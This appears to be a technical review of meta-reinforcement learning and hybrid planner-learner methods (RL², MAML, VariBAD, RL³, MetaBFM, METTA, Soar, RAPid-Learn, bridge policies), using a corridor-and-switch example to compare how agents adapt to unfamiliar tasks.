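ExpGen explores every new maze with the same fixed policy, and what it finds in one attempt does not help it in the next. *Meta-reinforcement learning* (meta-RL) trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to explore a new task and use what it finds. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes this as learning on two levels. The outer level runs during training and captures what the tasks have in common. The inner level adapts the agent to a particular task within a few attempts.

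The agent usually gets several episodes on the same task, which together form a *trial*, and training maximises the reward for the whole trial. Exploration then increases the total reward if the trial is long enough. Suppose a robot knows an exit worth 0.5, but could spend its first episode searching, earn nothing, and find an exit worth 1. Over five episodes, searching earns 4 and using the known exit earns 2.5. Over two episodes both earn 1, and in a single episode searching earns 0 while the known exit earns 0.5.

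Most meta-RL methods assume that all tasks share the same states and actions. They therefore allow for new goals, rewards and dynamics, but not for a new gripper that changes a robot's states or actions.

### Three ways to adapt

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a neural network's memory to learn new tasks quickly. At each step, the network receives the current state along with its previous action and reward. Its memory carries over between episodes on the same task and starts empty on each new task. During training, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward across all the episodes on a task. After that the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts only through its memory, much as a language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In its first episode on a new task, the agent searches in a way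 that led to high reward in training, and in later episodes it can go straight to what it found.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, changes the weights themselves. Training looks for starting weights θ from which a little ordinary learning achieves a lot. For each training task i, it works as follows:

1. The agent plays a few episodes with the weights θ.
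2. It takes a gradient step, which moves the weights in the direction that most increases its expected reward Jᵢ. A step of size α gives new weights θᵢ′ = θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ).
3. It plays a few more episodes with θᵢ′.
4. The outer level adjusts θ to increase the reward that θᵢ′ earns, averaged over the training tasks.

The agent repeats only steps 1 and 2 on a new task. It follows the same starting policy in its first episodes on every task, and its behaviour changes only after a gradient step.

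VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps an explicit belief about the task. One network reads the history of the trial and outputs a mean and a variance for each of a few numbers that describe the task. It learns these numbers together with a second network, which predicts the trial's states and rewards from them. The policy receives the belief along with the current state. The belief is vague in the first episode, and the policy has learned when gathering more information about the task is worthwhile. VariBAD therefore approximates the Bayes-adaptive policy, which treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state. RL² can learn something similar in its memory without a separate belief.

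According to *RL3* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023), gradient-based methods such as MAML typically cope better with tasks outside their training, but memory-based methods adapt faster.

### A goal outside the training range

Suppose a designer trains agents in a corridor of ten cells. Each agent starts every episode in cell 5 and must press a hidden switch to turn on the light. In every training task, the switch is in one of cells 6 to 10. The agents should learn to move right, press in each cell until the light comes on, and go directly to that cell in later episodes. The designer then moves the switch to cell 2.

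VariBAD's belief cannot represent the new position. An exact version would start with a probability of 1/5 for each of cells 6 to 10 and 0 for cell 2. If the switch always works, five failed presses eliminate every possibility and leave the belief undefined. If one press in ten fails, a sweep of the five cells multiplies each probability by 0.1. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so each goes back to 1/5. The robot then has no more reason to turn round than before, and could sweep the right-hand side forever.

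The agent would avoid this if its initial belief gave even a small probability to cells 1 to 4. A probability of 1% spread over those cells would rise to about 9% after one sweep, 50% after two and 91% after three. But a trained network only approximates such calculations, and its response to a history unlike any in training is hard to predict, though it may turn round by luck.

RL² has the same limitation. Going left never earned a reward in training, so training did not reinforce searching left when the usual search fails.

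MAML can in principle learn any position, because it keeps changing its weights, but its starting point may make this very slow. In a simplified version of the problem, the robot makes one choice between left and right, and its chance of going right is 1/(1 + e^−θ). If the training tasks had switches on both sides, a good starting point is θ = 0, where the two directions are equally likely. A gradient step with step size 12 then raises the chance of the correct direction from 50% to 95%. If all the training switches were on the right, training might raise θ to 5, where the chance of going left is 0.67%. When the switch is on the left, a gradient step with the same step size raises that chance only to 0.72%. In practice the robot estimates the gradient from a handful of episodes, and if it never goes left in any of them, every reward is 0 and the weights do not change.

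An agent that learns from recordings can misread even a familiar task. Suppose every recording with the switch on the right comes from a robot that always went right, and every recording with the switch on the left comes from one that always went left. The agent can then learn to identify the task from the direction of travel, so when it explores by going right, it concludes that the switch is on the right. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the agent's description of the task to predict the next state and reward. This encourages the description to depend on how the environment responds rather than on which actions the recorded robots tended to take.

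### RL³: adding ordinary action values

A more general remedy is to give the agent a source of information that does not depend on its training tasks. Bhatia and colleagues do this in RL³ by running an ordinary reinforcement learner inside RL². During each trial, this learner:

1. records where each action led from each state and what reward followed;
2. builds a simple model of the task from these records;
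3. uses the model to calculate the action values Q, by working backwards from the rewards;
4. passes the values for the current state to the RL² network, along with the number of times the agent has tried each action there.

The network also receives the usual history, and the records start afresh on each new task.

Action values summarise a history of any length in a fixed set of numbers, and the order of events makes no difference to them. They also become more accurate as the agent gains experience. Bhatia and colleagues express the most reward that an agent can expect, given what it knows, as

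best expected reward = (highest action value in the current state) + ε(history)

where ε corrects for errors in the action values. As those errors shrink, ε approaches 0, and the agent can ignore the history and pick the action with the highest value. The design does not force this shift. The network learns from its training how much to rely on the values.

If the corridor robot ever pressed the switch in cell 2, its action values would record the way back there, even though no training task had a switch in that cell. Before that first success, the values can't guide the robot to the switch. The counts show that it has never tried cells 1 to 4, but they help only if the network has learned to act on them. RL³ therefore seems likely to help an agent more with using what it has found than with finding it in the first place.

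Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with a strengthened version of RL² that used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The simplest test was a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chose among five levers that each paid 1 with an unknown probability. Here action values and counts contain all the relevant information. If a lever has paid 0.7 on average over ten pulls, it has paid out seven times, and the order of wins and losses is irrelevant. (If payouts varied continuously and some levers were more erratic than others, the agent would also need the variance.)

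| Test | RL² | RL³ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pulls | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| 500 pulls | 392.1 | 393.2 |
| 500 pulls, with payout probabilities drawn differently from training | 430.2 | 434.9 |

The two agents performed about equally well. The largest gap, 4.7 points, is less than twice the standard error of 2.8 on each score, so it could be due to chance. Bhatia and colleagues included this test mainly to check that the extra inputs didn't hurt performance.

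RL³ had a clearer advantage over RL² when the agents had longer to learn. In randomly generated worlds with 10 states and five actions, the two performed about equally in trials of up to 500 steps. In longer trials, RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse, both in worlds like those used in training and in less random ones.

The largest test used grids of 13 by 13 cells with obstacles, fatal tiles and wet tiles that made the agent slip sideways. The agents trained on standard grids, then faced versions with more obstacles, more wet tiles, more fatal tiles or goals only in the corners. In another version, moves were deterministic except on wet tiles. RL³ scored significantly higher than RL² on every version. Both agents' scores rose on the deterministic grid, but RL³ gained 80% more points than RL². Bhatia and colleagues think RL³ gained more because action values settle faster when moves have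 predictable results. Extra wet tiles made the grid less predictable, and both agents lost about the same number of points.

On these grids, RL³ took about twice as much computing time per trial as RL². A coarser version, which treats pairs of neighbouring cells as one when it calculates values, took only 10% more time than RL² and kept more than 90% of the performance. The full version needed only 30% as many training iterations to match RL², so training was faster overall.

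All these tests had at most 169 states, and the method needs a separate entry for each state. A robot arm with continuous joint angles would need some approximation, which Bhatia and colleagues have not tested. The altered grids also kept the same kinds of tile, so they contained nothing like the corridor's unexpected door.

### MetaBFM: inferring a new reward

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines meta-RL with *behavior foundation models*, which extend successor features. Such a model learns its own features φ from experience without rewards, and a policy for each possible list of weights z. When the agent is given a new reward, it finds the z for which φ · z best matches the rewards it has received, then follows the policy for that z. The rewards used in training do not limit its choice of z.

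The agent can do this while it acts. At each step it draws a z at random from those that fit the rewards so far, giving better fits a higher probability, and follows the policy for that z. When it has little evidence, its guesses vary, so it tries different policies.

These models work well in one fixed environment, but Grigsby and colleagues found that they fail when they train across several. The table shows this for a simulated humanoid trained to copy recorded movements, in some versions with varying wind and gravity. It gives the humanoid's average error in matching joint positions, where lower is better.

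| Training | Conditions like those in training | Conditions outside training |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with an estimate of the current conditions | 121.5 | 145.9 |

After training under varied conditions, the robot sometimes braced itself against wind when there was none. Adding a network that estimates the current dynamics from recent movements recovered most of the performance lost under familiar conditions. Outside the training range, varying the training conditions made much more difference than adding this network.

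MetaBFM, the full method, adds this estimate, a bonus for exploration and ordinary meta-RL on whatever rewards the designer can supply. Two settings, α and β, control how it chooses actions:

score of an action = (1 − α) × (its value for the inferred z) + α × (its learned value)

The learned value comes from training on (1 − β) × (exploration bonus) + β × (task reward). With α = β = 1, the agent behaves like an ordinary meta-RL agent and follows the rewards as it learned to in training. With α = β = 0, it infers the reward through z. With α = 1 and β = 0, it explores.

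In one test, which closely resembles the corridor, an agent started at the centre of a circle, with a hidden goal somewhere on the edge and a hidden wind pushing it off course. It could work out the wind by comparing the moves it chose with the moves it made, but it could learn about the goal only from the reward. The training goals covered every quarter of the circle except the upper left. With goals in the trained quarters, MetaBFM almost matched ordinary meta-RL. With goals in the upper left, it did significantly better when it inferred the reward. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training trials had only three.

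The reward in this test rose smoothly as the agent approached the goal. It was about 0.37 per step at the centre of the circle and about 0.14 on the side opposite the goal. The ordinary meta-RL agent therefore had evidence that it was going the wrong way, but had not learned to use that evidence for goals in the missing quarter. The corridor robot would get no such evidence, so it would gain less from inferring the reward.

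In another test, a simulated two-legged walker trained on 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, always with a reward for walking forwards. On new bodies, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-RL at walking. Ordinary meta-RL failed to follow the reward when the task was to walk backwards, crouch or walk in a crouch. MetaBFM improved steadily at all three when set to infer the reward, but in that setting it was noticeably worse than ordinary meta-RL at walking forwards.

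The designer therefore has to choose α and β for each task, and the best choice depends on whether the task is outside the training range. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed agent might need validation tasks or an automatic rule to set them. Such a rule would have the same problems as the detectors for unfamiliar situations.

### New parameters and new families

The tests so far gave agents new settings or rewards within one kind of task. Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as pushing an object or opening a door. Within each task, the object or goal can be in many positions. A designer can test an agent on new positions in a task it was trained on, or give it a harder test with a task it has never seen.

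When Grigsby and colleagues trained MetaBFM on a single family of tasks, it achieved almost perfect success on six tests with new goal positions. They then trained it on 45 families with 100 goal positions each. It performed about as well as ordinary meta-RL on those families, but its success rate was close to zero on the five held-out families, whether it followed the reward as in training or inferred it through z. Changing how much it explored while inferring the reward did not help.

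A further test suggests why. In all 50 environments, including the five held-out ones, Grigsby and colleagues replaced the reward with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. MetaBFM improved over many episodes by inferring the reward, while its other two settings stayed near chance. They had picked the hidden points from places the gripper reached when the agent explored, so the agent already had the necessary movements and only had to work out which one earned the reward. The held-out families probably require movements that it had never learned. The Meta-World results come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the success rates would vary between runs.

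*METTA* reports much better results. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, achieved success rates of over 50% on held-out families after training on either 10 or 45 families, up to about 40 percentage points ahead of earlier methods, averaged over five training runs. Their agent has two kinds of memory. Within an episode, it uses a small network f that keeps training as the agent acts. At each step, fixed transformations turn the latest experience into an input k and a target v, and a gradient step changes the network's weights M to bring its output closer to the target:

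M ← M − η∇ ½‖f(k) − v‖²

Here η is the step size. The targets come from the agent's own experience, so this learning continues even when the agent receives no reward. At the end of each episode the agent stores a summary, and in later episodes it looks up the summaries that seem most relevant.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Najar and colleagues showed the agent the goal's coordinates in the tests with several families, whereas Grigsby and colleagues hid them. An agent that can see the goal mainly has to recognise the kind of task, while MetaBFM had to discover both the task and the goal. The two groups also simulated different robot arms.

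Continued training of the memory does not seem to explain METTA's success on new families. When Najar and colleagues switched it off, performance on held-out families hardly changed in the test with 10 training families. Removing the summaries of earlier episodes had a larger effect, reducing the success rate to about 30%. Two common alternative types of network learned the training tasks but generalised much less well. The agent's internal descriptions of held-out tasks were close to those of related training tasks, so some of the new families may be similar enough to old ones for familiar behaviour to work.

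Continued training clearly helped when the agent had to discover something. In a task that involved pushing an object to a hidden goal, the full agent succeeded much more often in its first episode than the version without continued training, which was still behind after 25 episodes. The difference was also large in a maze that gave a reward only at the goal.

In the maze, some meta-RL agents make poor use of a failed attempt. Najar and colleagues measured the overlap between the cells an agent visited in one episode and those it visited in the next, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets).

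| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between episodes | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET, a transformer with a short memory | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |
| TrMRL, a transformer that reads the whole history | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |

TrMRL covered the same cells in every episode, even though its input included its earlier failures. METTA varied its route more but still repeated most of it. All three agents had trained in this maze with different starting points and goals, so they were repeating themselves on a familiar kind of task.

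### The value of more training tasks

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves a limit on how much worse an agent can do on new tasks than on its training tasks. The limit is a sum of three terms. One of them measures the mismatch between the two sets of tasks:

√(2D) / (1 − γ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the training and test tasks have the same distribution and grows as the two distributions become more different. The other two terms reflect how much the agent's learning depends on the particular tasks it trained on, and they can shrink as the number of training tasks grows. The mismatch term does not contain that number, so training on a million corridors with the switch on the right leaves it unchanged.

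With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10. Suppose the training switches are spread evenly over cells 6 to 10 and the test switches over all ten cells. D is then log 2, or about 0.69, and the mismatch term is 11.8. This is more than the largest possible return, so the limit rules nothing out. D would have to be 0.005 for the term to fall to 1. The result is therefore more useful for explaining what affects an agent's performance than for predicting it.

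Liu also splits the divergence into parts for starting states, dynamics (how the world responds) and rewards. A difference in starting states adds to the divergence once, while a change in dynamics or rewards can add to it at every step. In long tasks, a small change in dynamics can therefore loosen the limit more than a different starting state.

The limit is also infinite if training includes tasks that never occur in the test, even when the agent has practised everything it will need. Liu therefore derives a separate result for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and face only some of them. That result suggests that adding training tasks that are only weakly related to the test tasks has limited benefit and can even weaken the guarantee.

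Experiments also indicate that the kind of variety matters. Grigsby and colleagues trained ordinary meta-RL agents in a grid where the layout and the rewards could vary. Adding layouts or rewards helped, but the agents performed nearly as well on new tasks as on their training tasks only when they had trained on many layouts and many rewards. Designers can now generate new environments easily, but it is still difficult to anticipate every reward an agent may need to pursue.

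DeepMind's XLand is the best-known attempt to provide such variety on a large scale. It generates three-dimensional worlds and games for simulated agents. By 2021, DeepMind had trained agents on about 700,000 of these games. The agents could then make progress, without further learning, on some hand-written games that were not used in training, such as hide and seek.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), was trained with meta-RL. Its tasks have hidden rules, such as what two objects turn into when they touch, so it has to experiment. Its memory, used as in RL², is a large transformer, and its training curriculum favours tasks at the edge of its ability. On hand-written tasks held out of training, it adapted about as quickly as human players. Its performance improved with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set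 of training tasks.

This is strong evidence that broad training can teach an agent to run useful experiments instead of repeating a memorised search. But the test tasks used the same objects, controls and types of rule as the training tasks, in combinations the agent had not met. Broad training makes it less likely that a task will fall outside the agent's range, but these results don't show that the agent can cope when one does. Broad training is also expensive. Grigsby and colleagues note that generating the Adaptive Agent's tasks took a team of developers working with a commercial game engine.

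An alternative to meta-RL is to train one policy on many tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, then fine-tune it on the new task. Mandi, Abbeel and James compared the two approaches in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022), using video games and simulated robot tasks. They tested agents on entirely new tasks rather than variations of the training tasks. Fine-tuning did as well as meta-RL or better, and it tended to be simpler and need less computation.

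That comparison is older than MetaBFM and METTA, and neither Grigsby and colleagues nor Najar and colleagues report a comparison with fine-tuning. It still weakens the case for choosing meta-RL specifically to handle new families of tasks. Meta-RL has a clearer advantage when the new task resembles the training tasks and the agent has only a few episodes to adapt. Fine-tuning usually needs more practice, and it depends on finding some reward. A robot that starts with a strong habit of going right may take a long time to reach the switch in cell 2, no matter how its designer plans to update its weights.

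## Handing the problem to a planner or a new reinforcement learner

The agents in the previous section approached new tasks with the policy or learning procedure they had acquired in training. An agent can instead *escalate* by passing the problem to a slower procedure that works on more problems, then return to its ordinary skills once the obstacle is gone. If it also stores the solution, it may not have to escalate the next time.

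### An impasse in Soar

Soar, a program for general problem solving, is an early and unusually complete version of this idea. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented it in *SOAR* as a foundation for general intelligence. Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. Some rules propose *operators*, which are actions in the world or steps of reasoning, and others record preferences between them. If the preferences single out one operator, Soar applies it. Otherwise, it reaches an *impasse* and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Soar can use all its knowledge in the subgoal, and a further impasse there creates another subgoal.

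One of their examples is the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board. The rows at the start are 2 8 3, then 1 6 4, then 7 and 5 with a gap between them. In the goal they are 1 2 3, then 8 and 4 with a gap between them, then 7 6 5. Soar makes its first move as follows:

1. Rules propose three operators, which slide the 6 down, the 5 left or the 7 right into the gap. No preference favours any of them, so Soar reaches an impasse.
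2. Soar creates a subgoal to choose between the three. General-purpose rules, which come with the program, propose evaluating each move in turn.
3. Soar selects the evaluation of the first move, but it has no rule that supplies the answer. This is a second impasse, and it creates a second subgoal.
4. In the second subgoal, Soar tries the move in memory without touching the real board. The 6 lands where the goal requires it, so a rule gives the move a score of 1.
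5. Soar evaluates the other moves in the same way. Each takes a tile out of its correct place and scores −1.
6. Soar records a preference for moving the 6, which resolves the first impasse, and makes the move.

When the second subgoal ends, Soar also learns a rule through a process called *chunking*. It traces the score back through the rules that produced it and collects the facts they tested that existed before the subgoal began. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the score becomes its result. The new rule gives the move under evaluation a score of 1 if the move slides a tile into the gap and the goal has that tile in that cell. None of the earlier rules tested the number 6, so the new rule doesn't include it and works for any tile. Soar can use the new rule later in the same puzzle.

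### How much the stored rules save

On a longer eight puzzle with a different starting board, Soar examined 20 board positions without chunking and 15 when it stored rules along the way. On a second attempt, with all the rules in place, it examined 10. With only the rules it had stored while solving the shorter puzzle above, it examined 16.

Laird and colleagues ran a larger test with R1-Soar, which did part of the work of an industrial program for configuring computers. They varied how many hand-written rules it had for choosing between operators, then counted the decisions it made on one order.

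| Hand-written rules | Decisions without chunking | Decisions while chunking | Rules stored | Decisions on a repeat of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

The last column mostly measures memory, since the order was identical. The first row is more informative because R1-Soar cut its decisions by 72% during a single attempt without any expert advice. But ten hand-written rules did better than the 59 more specific rules it stored.

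Chunking makes a decision faster but doesn't improve it. If the scoring method in the eight puzzle gives a position the wrong score, the stored rule repeats the mistake. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a newer version of chunking that produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the subgoal, but that reasoning can still rest on false assumptions about the world.

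In Laird's classification, the corridor robot reaches an *operator no-change* impasse when it has selected "move right" and gets nowhere, because the same operator stays selected from one decision to the next. The same impasse occurs when an action takes a while, and then the robot usually only needs to wait. If the robot looks ahead in a subgoal, it will probably conclude again that moving right works, because its model contains no doors. Soar can try other operators in the world, and its later versions include reinforcement learning, but something has to supply the movement the robot lacks.

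### RAPid-Learn: a small learning problem around the failure

*RAPid-Learn* gets the missing movement from a new reinforcement learner. Its agent plans with symbolic operators and runs the plan until an operator does not have its expected effects. If the agent already has a learned policy for that failure, it runs the policy. Otherwise it sets up a learning problem for only the failed step.

In each practice episode, the agent follows its plan up to the failed operator, and the learner then takes over. The learner can use low-level actions, any new actions, and operators such as "approach the tree". It succeeds when it achieves the effects of the failed operator, or of a later operator that depended on them, provided the planner can find a plan from there to the goal. The rewards are:

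- 1,000 for reaching such a state;
- −350 for reaching a state with the right effects but no remaining plan, which ends the episode;
- −1 for every other step.

The agent also uses its knowledge to guide exploration. It sometimes has the planner take it to a new object before the learner starts. It also favours new actions and the failed operator when it explores. One version adjusts each action's score by

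c √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of steps so far, N is how often the agent has tried the action, and c sets the strength of the adjustment. With c = 1 and t = 100, the adjustment is 2.15 for an action tried once and 0.43 for one tried 25 times. The agent adds it for favoured actions and subtracts it for the rest. The subtraction therefore weighs most heavily on the ordinary actions it has tried least.

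When the learner succeeds often enough, the agent stores the learned policy as a new *executor* for the failed operator and continues the plan. The policy can express details that the planner's symbols can't, such as the need to stand one block away from the tree before placing the tap in the rubber-tree example.

### Results in a Minecraft-like world

The tests took place on a 12 by 12 grid, where the agent had to make a pogo stick. Each test introduced one or two changes. The researchers compared three versions of RAPid-Learn with two agents that had learned the whole task by reinforcement learning and then kept training. The *policy reuse* agent started from its old policy, and the *actor-critic transfer* agent also kept its old value estimates. The table gives the average number of steps each agent took to adapt and its success rate afterwards, over ten trials. The guided version uses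 the formula above, and the unguided one uses ε-greedy exploration.

| Change | RAPid-Learn, guided | RAPid-Learn, unguided | Actor-critic transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber requires a tap in front of a new kind of tree | 28,500 (95%) | 37,300 (91%) | Did not converge |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire; the agent has an axe and water | 4,020 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) |
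| Trees need an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 (95%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 (98%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) |
| Trees no longer yield logs, but the agent can scrape planks from them | 6,820 (86%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) |

The guided version adapted between 10 and 44 times faster than actor-critic transfer wherever both succeeded. Policy reuse took about three to six times as long as actor-critic transfer, and it also failed to converge on the rubber tree change. That change was hard because the agent had to adapt twice. After it learned to get rubber, the next operator in its plan failed too, because the new tree was unbreakable.

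The success rates are less one-sided. When the agent had to find an axe, unguided RAPid-Learn finished soonest of the three agents in the table but succeeded less often than actor-critic transfer. On the scraping task, guided RAPid-Learn had the lowest success rate of the three.

It is also unclear how much the guidance helps. The guided version was faster in only two of the five tests, and its result on the rubber tree, 28,500 steps, varied by about 21,500 between trials. On the scraping task it took four times as long as the unguided version, possibly because it kept favouring the failed operator (breaking a tree), which no longer produced logs. In the axe tests, by contrast, that operator works again once the agent is holding the axe.

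The transfer agents had no planner, so the large gap between them and RAPid-Learn reflects both the benefit of a planner and the benefit of learning only one step. The comparison doesn't show how RAPid-Learn would perform against another method with the same planner.

### Bridge policies: learning when to hand back control

Li and colleagues let the learner decide when it has finished, instead of using a fixed test as RAPid-Learn does. When the planner's policy signals that it is stuck, a *bridge policy* takes over. Its actions include all the robot's skills and low-level commands, plus CallPlanner, which makes a new plan and follows it until the robot reaches the goal, runs out of time or gets stuck again. The learner treats each use of CallPlanner as one action, however many moves it involves.

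The only reward is 1 for achieving the task's goal, and the discount factor is 0.8. Suppose the corridor has ten cells, with a closed door between the second and third, and opening the door takes two low-level actions. The robot is in the second cell when it gets stuck. It could then do any of the following:

| Behaviour | Learner's actions | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door, then call the planner | 3 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
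| Call the planner too early, open the door, then call it again | 4 | 0.8³ = 0.51 |
| Open the door, walk to the light and press the switch | 11 | 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 |

The learner therefore gets the most reward by opening the door and immediately returning control to the planner, and nobody has to tell it when to do so. If there is a second door, the planner walks the robot to it and gets stuck, and the same bridge policy runs again.

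Li and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds, with eight independent runs in each:

- *Light Switch Door* is the corridor. The test corridors had 10 to 20 cells and two to four doors.
- *Doorknobs* has a robot that must reach a target room, with a planner that does not know about doors. The robot trained on grids of two by two rooms, then faced up to 25 rooms and two to five doors.
- *Coffee* requires a robot to put a jug in a coffee machine, turn the machine on and pour. The jug starts at the wrong angle, so the robot has to rotate it before it can grasp it.

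In all three worlds, the bridge policy did better than a reinforcement learner with no planner, a planner that kept retrying, and an agent that acted at random whenever the planner got stuck. In the first two worlds, it reached its final performance after about 150 practice runs of at most 100 steps each.

When Li and colleagues removed CallPlanner, the learner still earned high rewards in training on the small Doorknobs grids, because it could learn the entire route. On larger grids it did much worse, and in all three worlds it tended to get stuck after overcoming the first obstacle. They also tried giving the learner the whole state instead of only the nearest object the robot could interact with. This slowed learning, and in Doorknobs the state was so large that they could not complete the test.

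Each of these simple worlds contains one kind of obstacle. Coffee has only one instance of its obstacle, so it does not test whether the policy works repeatedly.

### Why it is cheaper to learn only the missing piece

Calling a planner helps mainly by making the first reward easier to find. Suppose the corridor robot has six commands: left, right, press, two movements that together open the door, and CallPlanner. A robot choosing at random has a 1 in 216 chance of opening the door and calling the planner in its first three commands. Without CallPlanner, it has five commands and the shortest route to the light takes eleven steps, so its chance of choosing them all in a row is about 1 in 49 million. Routes with wasted moves also reach the light, so the true gap is smaller, but it grows with the length of the corridor.

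Once the robot finds a reward, it also has less to learn, because it needs values only for the situations around the door. It does not risk overwriting what it knows about walking or switches. Because the policy doesn't depend on the rest of the task, the robot can use it in a different corridor.

The saving depends on the planner being right about everything else. If every second step of the plan now fails, the agent has to learn most of the task anyway and keeps wasting time on plans that do not work.

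RAPid-Learn and bridge policies both follow this strategy, but they give the learner different help:

| | RAPid-Learn | Bridge policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner observes | The nearest object of each kind in eight directions, and the agent's inventory | The nearest object the robot can interact with |
| Reward | For repairing the failed step, with a penalty for leaving no plan | Only for achieving the final goal |
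| Return of control | When the required effects hold and a plan exists | When the learned policy chooses CallPlanner |
| Exploration | Favours new objects, new actions and the failed operator | ε-greedy |
| What the agent stores | One policy for each failed operator | One policy for all obstacles |

RAPid-Learn's agent earns its reward sooner because it doesn't have to finish the task first. But it must either repair the failed step or achieve one of the later effects itself. A bridge policy can earn its reward in any way that lets the planner succeed. If the shorter of two routes to a room has a jammed door, for example, the policy could in principle learn to walk back to a place from which the planner chooses the longer route. Li and colleagues argue that this lets their method handle a wider range of environments, but that it may need much more practice when tasks are complex. They did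 not test it directly against RAPid-Learn.

### Steps that the agent cannot undo

Exploration can use up something that the rest of the plan needs. An agent might get past the burning crafting table but lose the wood for the pogo stick, so RAPid-Learn checks whether a plan still exists. Ignoring discounting, each percentage point of risk that no plan remains lowers the learner's expected return by 13.5 points, a hundredth of the difference between the rewards for ending with a plan (1,000) and without one (−350). The learner should therefore accept up to 13 extra steps to make its solution one percentage point safer.

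This penalty has two gaps. It applies only when the agent has produced the right effects, so an agent that breaks its only tap before getting any rubber loses one point per step until time runs out. The check also relies on the planner's model. If the model does not include the damage, the planner will still find a plan, and the agent will earn 1,000 for reaching a state from which it cannot finish.

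A bridge policy has no such penalty, so ruining the task earns it 0, the same as failing to open the door. Li and colleagues suggest restricting the available actions where some are unsafe, but leave that to later work.

In both methods, the agent learns about irreversible steps mainly by taking them and then starting a new episode. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a robot in a building may not get a second attempt. Even the quickest result in the RAPid-Learn comparison, about 1,300 steps, would take a physical robot a long time.

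### Looking for the problem in the wrong place

Both methods start learning where the plan failed, but the cause may be elsewhere. Suppose a robot picks up the wrong key in one room and then cannot unlock a door in another. The failed operator is "unlock", so RAPid-Learn would start each practice episode at the door with the wrong key in the robot's hand. The learner would have to discover that it should go back for the right key, which may take far longer than learning a new way to pick up keys.

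The choice of what the learner observes can make this worse. If the door opens from a control panel across the room, the nearest object is still the door, and a bridge policy that observes only the door has no information about where the panel is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their way of selecting objects is unlikely to work in more realistic environments. RAPid-Learn observes more, but it assumes that whatever is new caused the failure. If a robot's gripper broke on the day somebody put a new vase on the table, RAPid-Learn would wrongly treat the vase as the cause.

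The agent can also confuse two problems that look alike. RAPid-Learn looks up a stored policy by the name of the failed operator. If "move right" fails once because of a door and later because of a heavy box, the agent will run its door-opening policy on the box. Li and colleagues expect their single bridge policy to have similar trouble with several kinds of obstacle. An agent would need to recognise which kind of obstacle it faces, which is again a problem of detecting novelty.

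### Storing the new skill

A stored solution can be too specific or too general. Laird and colleagues tested R1-Soar on 15 computer orders and let it store rules as it went. During the first pass it needed 14% fewer decisions on average, mainly because it reused rules within the same order. Rules from earlier orders made little difference. Many of the original rules tested for particular numbers when they could have compared two values, which made the learned rules too narrow. Other learned rules were too broad and led R1-Soar down wrong paths, and it wasted time before recovering.

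Later versions of Soar can correct some of these mistakes. Laird describes rules that store a numerical estimate of how good an operator is. Chunking sets the initial estimate from the reasoning in a subgoal, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it as the agent observes the results.

RAPid-Learn stores its new skill only as a policy, without a symbolic description that the planner could use. The researchers say such a description is difficult to provide when the policy is a neural network. The planner therefore keeps using the old operator, and the agent tries that operator again before turning to the stored policy. Retrying is harmless at a closed door, but would be a bad idea if the failed action had broken something.

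Lorang, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding-up Continual Learning through Information Gains in Novel Experiences*, extended RAPid-Learn so that what the agent learns from one new problem can help with the next. Their learner takes its goal as an input and starts each new problem with the network weights from earlier ones. It also learns from failed attempts by treating whatever it achieved as if that had been the goal, a technique called *hindsight experience replay*. For example, an agent trying to cut wood might learn to fill a hollow object with water, which becomes useful later if the crafting table catches fire. They report that the agent needed much less practice than earlier hybrid methods in tests with three changes. However, the designer has to reserve network inputs for objects and goals that have not yet appeared, and the method does not work out which earlier policy is best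 to start from.

### When stored solutions slow the agent down

A stored rule can be correct and still cost more than it saves. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured how chunking affected both the number of actions in Soar's reasoning and the time that each one took. Four of their eight tasks show the range:

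| Task | Number of actions | Time per action | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times fewer | 1.1 times longer | 10.3 times faster |
| Water-jug puzzle | 9.1 times fewer | 1.8 times longer | 5.2 times faster |
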